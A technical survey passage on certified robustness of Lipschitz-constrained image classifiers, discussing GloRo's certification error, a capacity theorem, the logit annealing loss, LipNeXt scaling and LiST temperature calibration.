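Tobler and colleagues exploited the rescaling error by training an MNIST network without robustness training, then repeatedly halving the weights in one layer and doubling those in the next. This barely changes what the network computes. GloRo's code reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at a radius of 1.58, but Tobler's team found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified digits.

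GloRo estimates each layer's Lipschitz constant with the power method, which repeatedly applies the layer to a vector and measures how much the vector stretches. The estimate approaches the true maximum from below, so stopping early gives a constant that is too small and a certified radius that is too large. Leino and colleagues accepted rough estimates during training but required the method to converge before certification. Even a converged estimate is not a guaranteed upper bound. Tobler and colleagues instead used Gram iteration, which approaches the maximum from above, and they proved their certifier's code correct with a program verifier.

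For networks trained in the normal way, replacing GloRo's code with the verified certifier lowered certified accuracy by only 0.01 points on MNIST, 0.03 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.22 on CIFAR-10. Some of that drop may be due to the new bound being more conservative rather than to false certificates from the old one. Murray found no false certificates for test images at these three networks' standard radii.

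The published GloRo figures are therefore probably close to correct, but this evidence comes from small, dense ReLU networks. The verified certifier doesn't handle convolutions, and it took 19 hours to compute the bounds even for the dense CIFAR-10 network. LiResNet also relies on the power method, so its results have the same theoretical gap. An error of 0.22 points would be small compared with the gains from architecture or generated data, but it is twice the difference between EMMA and the TRADES-style loss for LiResNet on CIFAR-10.

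## Limited model capacity and the losses of 2025 and 2026

In 2025, Lai and colleagues proposed a loss that relaxes the requirement on samples that are already safe, whereas EMMA relaxes it on those furthest from a certificate. They argue that a network with a small Lipschitz constant has limited capacity and can't give every training sample a large margin, so enlarging a safe sample's margin leaves less capacity for the others. Brau and colleagues similarly describe the losses for Lipschitz networks as "allocation policies for a fixed margin budget".

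### The capacity theorem

The argument rests on *Rademacher complexity*, which measures how well a class of functions can fit noise. A coin toss assigns each of n training samples a sign, +1 or −1. The network in the class that best fits these signs has high losses on samples marked +1 and low losses on those marked −1, which maximizes the average product of sign and loss. The complexity R is the expected value of this maximum over all possible tosses. For a loss between 0 and 1, R is near 0 if no network in the class can fit the signs and 0.5 if every pattern of signs has a network that fits it.

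Theorem 1 in the paper concerns the clipped hinge loss with threshold θ. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set,

average training loss ≥ P − 2R − 3·√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)),

where P is the probability that the network misclassifies a new sample. With 50,000 images and δ = 0.05, the last term is only 0.016. The proof is short:

- The clipped hinge is 1 for every misclassified sample, so its average on new data is at least P.
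- By a standard result, the average on new data exceeds the average on the training set by at most 2R plus the last term.
- Rearranging gives a floor under the training loss.

The Lipschitz constant L affects the floor on the loss through R. The clipped hinge changes by at most 1/θ per unit of margin, and the scores change by at most L per unit of input, so Lai and colleagues bound R by L/θ times the average length of the training inputs. A smaller L or a larger θ lowers this bound. As R shrinks, the floor rises towards P.

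### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that when R is small, the training loss can't be much lower than the loss on new data, which rules out severe overfitting. It doesn't show that the loss on new data must be high, because it takes P as given.

The floor is also too low to explain why few samples reach a threshold. It cannot exceed P, and Lai and colleagues' larger CIFAR-10 network misclassifies 18.4% of test images. Even with R = 0, the theorem would require an average training loss of only about 0.17, and a network could have that loss with 83% of its training images at or above θ.

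With realistic numbers, the bound on R is uninformative. A CIFAR-10 image whose 3,072 values are all 0.5 has an ℓ2 length of 27.7, so for L = 1 and θ = 2 the bound is about 14, although R cannot exceed 0.5. The floor becomes positive only at thresholds above 300, far beyond any margin these networks reach. The bound also doesn't shrink as the training set grows, whereas the standard results that Chiron and colleagues cite for norm-controlled networks shrink in proportion to L/√n.

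Direct measurements of how well 1-Lipschitz networks fit noise suggest that capacity is not scarce at small radii. In the random-label experiment by Béthune and colleagues, one such network certified most of its training images at 36/255. A class of networks that can do this has high complexity at the matching threshold. The same network certified far fewer images at larger radii. Capacity could be scarce there, but the loss also did not require a margin that large.

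The Lipschitz bound L alone doesn't determine capacity either. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) compares several kinds of layer on MNIST at ten Lipschitz bounds from 10 to 100. At a bound of 100, the training cross-entropy of the paper's best method is 2.5 times lower than that of Sandwich layers, an earlier design. Another design, CPL, has the lowest loss at bounds up to 16.7. Test accuracy varies only from 98.05% to 98.79%.

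The most direct evidence for a capacity limit is that the largest training margins stayed below 2 even when Lai and colleagues strengthened certificate regularisation. But that limit could come from the network class or from the training. The theorem can't distinguish between these causes because its lower bound applies to every network in the class, including those that gradient descent never finds. In ℓ∞-distance nets, changing only the loss raised certified accuracy, so the hinge-trained networks had not reached the limit of their capacity.

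### Logit annealing

The *logit annealing loss* takes cross-entropy with an offset ξ and a temperature T, and multiplies it by a factor that shrinks as the network becomes more confident:

−T · (1 − p)^β · log p,

where p is the probability of the true class after subtracting ξ from its score and dividing all scores by T. The factor comes from focal loss, an earlier loss that gives less weight to easy samples. Lai and colleagues use T = 0.75, ξ = 2 and β = 5. Setting β to 0 gives back the loss that Prach and Lampert introduced.

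With two classes, p = 1/(1 + e^((ξ − margin)/T)), and differentiating the loss gives a pull on the margin of

(1 − p)^β · [1 − p + β · p · log(1/p)].

The table uses the published settings. A certificate at 108/255 needs a margin of 0.6.

| Sample | Margin | Loss | Pull without annealing | Pull with annealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badly misclassified | −0.80 | 2.50 | 0.98 | 1.26 |
| Just short of a certificate | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 1.11 |
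| Certified | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Certified with room to spare | 1.50 | 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| At the offset | 2.00 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.07 |

Annealing therefore takes effect well beyond the tested radii. The pull falls to 0.5 at a margin of about 1.27, which guarantees a radius of 0.90, more than twice 108/255. A sample that has only just been certified still has almost the full pull.

Misclassified samples also keep a large gradient, which peaks at 1.31 near a margin of −0.2. The clipped hinge of 2021 reduced the training effort spent on samples that were unlikely to be certified, whereas logit annealing reduces it for samples that no longer need help. If capacity is limited, both reductions should help, but Lai and colleagues test only the second.

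More classes delay the annealing. If all 99 wrong classes in CIFAR-100 had the same score, p would be only 0.01 at a margin of 2, and the pull would rise slightly, from 1.02 at a margin of zero to 1.16 at 2. Real scores are not tied, so some annealing probably occurs, but less than with two classes.

The trained networks show a more even spread of margins. On CIFAR-100, logit annealing gave a median certified radius of 0.284, higher than either cross-entropy or certificate regularisation. The variance of the radii was 9% higher than with cross-entropy, a much smaller increase than with certificate regularisation, and the upper tail was shorter than with either.

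### Separating the loss from the new layer

The same paper introduces a new orthogonal layer, BRO, which computes

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

from an unconstrained matrix V. This matrix reverses the part of a vector that lies in the space spanned by V's columns and leaves the rest alone, so lengths don't change. Unlike two earlier designs, SOC and LOT, it needs no iterative approximation. BRONet is the network that Lai and colleagues built mainly from these layers.

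The table shows the change in percentage points when logit annealing is introduced, with the network kept fixed to isolate the effect of the loss. In the first five rows, logit annealing replaces another loss in small ten-layer networks. The rows for certificate regularisation are averages over nine networks on CIFAR-100 and seven on TinyImageNet, with different widths and layers. In the last four rows, logit annealing is combined with EMMA in BRONet.

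| Comparison | Dataset | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces cross-entropy | CIFAR-10 | −0.6 | +1.3 | +2.4 | +3.4 |
| Replaces cross-entropy | CIFAR-100 | +0.1 | +1.3 | +1.9 | +1.7 |
| Replaces cross-entropy | TinyImageNet | +1.4 | +1.8 | +1.2 | +1.3 |
| Replaces certificate regularisation | CIFAR-100 | 0.0 | +0.6 | +0.6 | +0.3 |
| Replaces certificate regularisation | TinyImageNet | +0.9 | +0.7 | +0.7 | +0.3 |
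| Added to EMMA | CIFAR-10 | +0.6 | +0.4 | +0.1 | −0.5 |
| Added to EMMA | CIFAR-100 | +0.7 | 0.0 | +0.5 | +1.1 |
| Added to EMMA | TinyImageNet | +0.7 | +2.1 | +1.9 | +2.0 |
| Added to EMMA | ImageNet | +0.5 | +1.2 | +2.1 | +2.1 |

The comparison with cross-entropy overstates the benefit of annealing, because it also introduces the offset and temperature, and no run with β = 0 separates their effects. The runs at other values of β suggest that annealing doesn't help at the largest radius. On CIFAR-100, raising β from 1 to 7 lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 from 17.2% to 16.1%, while accuracy at 36/255 rose only from 35.5% to 35.7%. This fits a term that weakens the training signal for examples with large margins. Most of the gain over cross-entropy at 108/255 therefore probably comes from the offset and temperature.

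The advantage at 108/255 shrinks to 0.3 points when the baseline is certificate regularisation, which already rewards large margins. The paper does not make this comparison on CIFAR-10, where certificate regularisation had its largest known effect.

The results with EMMA fit the capacity argument better. Adding logit annealing helps most on TinyImageNet and ImageNet, where the networks have the most trouble fitting the data. It lowers certified accuracy at 108/255 on CIFAR-10, by 2.0 points for a smaller BRONet. When Lai and colleagues added four million generated images to CIFAR-10, which makes the training set harder to fit, logit annealing raised LiResNet's certified accuracy at 108/255 by 1.1 points. The two CIFAR-10 results come from different architectures, so the comparison is only suggestive. Lai and colleagues also acknowledge that their results at 108/255 are less consistent, and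 they took the loss settings from small CIFAR-100 networks without retuning them.

On ImageNet, Lai and colleagues started from LiResNet and made three changes one after another. The table shows what each added.

| Change | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit annealing | +0.5 | +1.3 | +1.6 | +1.8 |
| Norm-preserving pooling | +1.0 | +0.5 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| BRO layers | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1.1 | +0.8 |

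The loss accounts for about two thirds of the total gain in certified accuracy at 108/255 but only a quarter of the gain in clean accuracy. Adding the loss last still gives 2.1 points at 108/255, so the order of the changes makes little difference. With the loss and generated images already in use, BRO layers changed certified accuracy at 108/255 by +0.3 points on CIFAR-10 and −0.4 points on CIFAR-100.

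Part of the remaining shortfall at large radii may come from a loose certificate. Lai and colleagues ran AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, on the smaller BRONet. At 108/255 on CIFAR-10, the network still classified 62.6% of test images correctly under attack, but only 40.4% were certified. Either stronger attacks would succeed on many of the 22% in between, or those predictions are robust and the Lipschitz bound is too loose to prove it. In the hinge-trained ℓ∞-distance nets, this undecided group was at most about 7%.

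### Larger networks

If the Lipschitz constant limited capacity as the theorem suggests, a larger network with the same constant would gain little. This can be tested with LipNeXt, a 2026 architecture by Hu and colleagues, whose networks range from 64 million to two billion parameters and all have L = 1. Each block multiplies the features by orthogonal matrices and, instead of using convolutions, shifts some features to neighbouring positions in the image. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves length only if it is a shift, possibly with a change of sign. The optimiser moves the weights along the set of orthogonal matrices, which takes less computation than rebuilding an orthogonal matrix from free parameters at every step.

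LipNeXt trains with EMMA and without logit annealing. On ImageNet, the training radius rises to 1.5 times the test radius. The table shows results from separate models trained for testing at ε = 1.

| Network | Parameters | Clean | Certified at ε = 1 | Correct images certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 18.8% | 14.2% | 76% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 40.2% | 21.1% | 52% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 41.0% | 22.4% | 55% |

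LipNeXt's certified accuracy is eight points higher than LiResNet's because it classifies far more images correctly, although it can certify a smaller share of those images than LiResNet can of its own.

On 400 ImageNet classes, Hu and colleagues widened a 32-layer LipNeXt network in four steps, roughly doubling the number of parameters each time. Certified accuracy at ε = 1 rose from 22.9% to 24.5%, 26.2%, 28.2% and 30.0%, with no sign of levelling off. Extra depth helped less and stopped helping beyond 64 layers. The smaller networks therefore had too few parameters, and the limit set by L = 1 must lie beyond the accuracy they reached. The theorem's bound on R can't explain the trend because it doesn't depend on the number of parameters.

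CIFAR-10 has far fewer training images, and there a larger network can do worse at large radii. Figures are in per cent.

| Parameters | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million | no | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| 256 million | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| 256 million | yes | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| 512 million | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

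Hu and colleagues attribute the drop at 108/255 to robust overfitting, in which robustness on the training images stops carrying over to new ones. A low Rademacher complexity would prevent this. Adding generated images to the training set raises the 256-million-parameter network's certified accuracy at 108/255 by 11.6 points, far more than any change of loss in the ablations. The returns from more data diminish, though. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement by Prach and Lampert in which each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5% of certified accuracy.

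LipNeXt now has the best published ℓ2 results in most settings, but its advantage is smallest at the largest radius, 108/255. Without generated data, AOL still leads on CIFAR-10 at this radius, and the largest LipNeXt ties with SLL on CIFAR-100 at 22.2%. With generated data on CIFAR-100, a LipNeXt with 512 million parameters certifies 28.3%, while an 83-million-parameter network with SOC layers and logit annealing certifies 27.8%. Nobody appears to have published a LipNeXt trained with logit annealing, so it is unknown whether the two gains would combine.

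Brau and colleagues raise a separate concern about the certificates. LipNeXt trains with 16-bit numbers, approximates its orthogonal updates with a short series, and corrects the accumulated error once per epoch. Whether L is at most 1 therefore depends on the arithmetic throughout training.

### Temperature and the Lipschitz constant

The networks in these comparisons also differ in temperature, which sets how much capacity goes toward margins. *LiST*, Chiron and colleagues' method, treats the temperature T and the Lipschitz constant L as one setting, because multiplying a 1-Lipschitz network's scores by L is the same as dividing them by T = 1/L. A constant of 4 is therefore equivalent to a temperature of 0.25 in a 1-Lipschitz network. Any offset must also be divided by T, so logit annealing's settings of T = 0.75 and ξ = 2 correspond to L = 1.33 and an offset of 2.67.

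The equivalence holds only during training, when using a different L changes what the network learns. Dividing a finished network's scores by T divides both its margins and its Lipschitz constant by T, so every certified radius stays the same.

Chiron and colleagues use calibration to choose L. At the end of each epoch, they find the temperature T* that gives the lowest cross-entropy on a held-out tenth of the training data, then replace L with L/T*. For example, if L is 40 and T* is 1.25, which means the network is overconfident, the next epoch uses L = 32. Once L has varied by less than 0.1% over 30 epochs, they freeze it and train for another 100 epochs on all the data. On CIFAR-10, starting values of L from 0.01 to 10 led to final values within 3% of each other. The search took about 2,200 epochs.

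The experiments compare LiST against fixed constants on one architecture. The last column shows the share of CIFAR-10 test images that the network classifies correctly under AutoAttack at a radius of 0.5, slightly above 108/255.

| Lipschitz constant | Equivalent temperature | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | Under attack at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 63.1% | 55.9% | 47.5% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 78.2% | 62.1% | 51.8% |
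| 16 | 0.063 | 85.5% | 47.2% | 46.1% |
| 32 | 0.031 | 86.7% | 30.8% | 41.9% |
| 128 | 0.008 | 88.6% | 0.8% | 32.8% |
| LiST, no offset (34.7) | 0.029 | 86.6% | 34.5% | 43.3% |
| LiST, offset 3 | not stated | 76.9% | 63.1% | 53.0% |

Without an offset, LiST settles at a Lipschitz constant that suits clean accuracy much better than certification. At L = 34.7, a certificate at 36/255 needs a margin of 6.9, where the gradient of two-class cross-entropy with respect to the margin has a magnitude of only 0.001. At L = 4, the required margin is 0.8 and the magnitude is 0.31. An offset of 3 strengthens the gradient at larger margins and gives the highest certified accuracy in the table, but clean accuracy is almost ten points lower than without an offset.

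Chiron and colleagues report no certified accuracy beyond 36/255, so the only evidence at a large radius is accuracy under attack, where LiST with an offset is 1.2 points ahead of the network with L = 4. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) uses temperature for the same trade-off in networks that label every pixel of an image. High temperatures favour accuracy in that paper, so its temperature seems to multiply the scores instead of dividing them.

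Calibration and certification can even move in opposite directions. With 10,000 training images instead of 50,000, LiST set L to 15.7 instead of 34.7. Clean accuracy fell from 86.9% to 77.4%, but certified accuracy at 36/255 rose from 25.8% to 37.6%. The paper's main comparison gives 34.5%, not 25.8%, for what appears to be the same 50,000-image setting, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy. Certified accuracy is higher with the smaller training set whichever figure is used.
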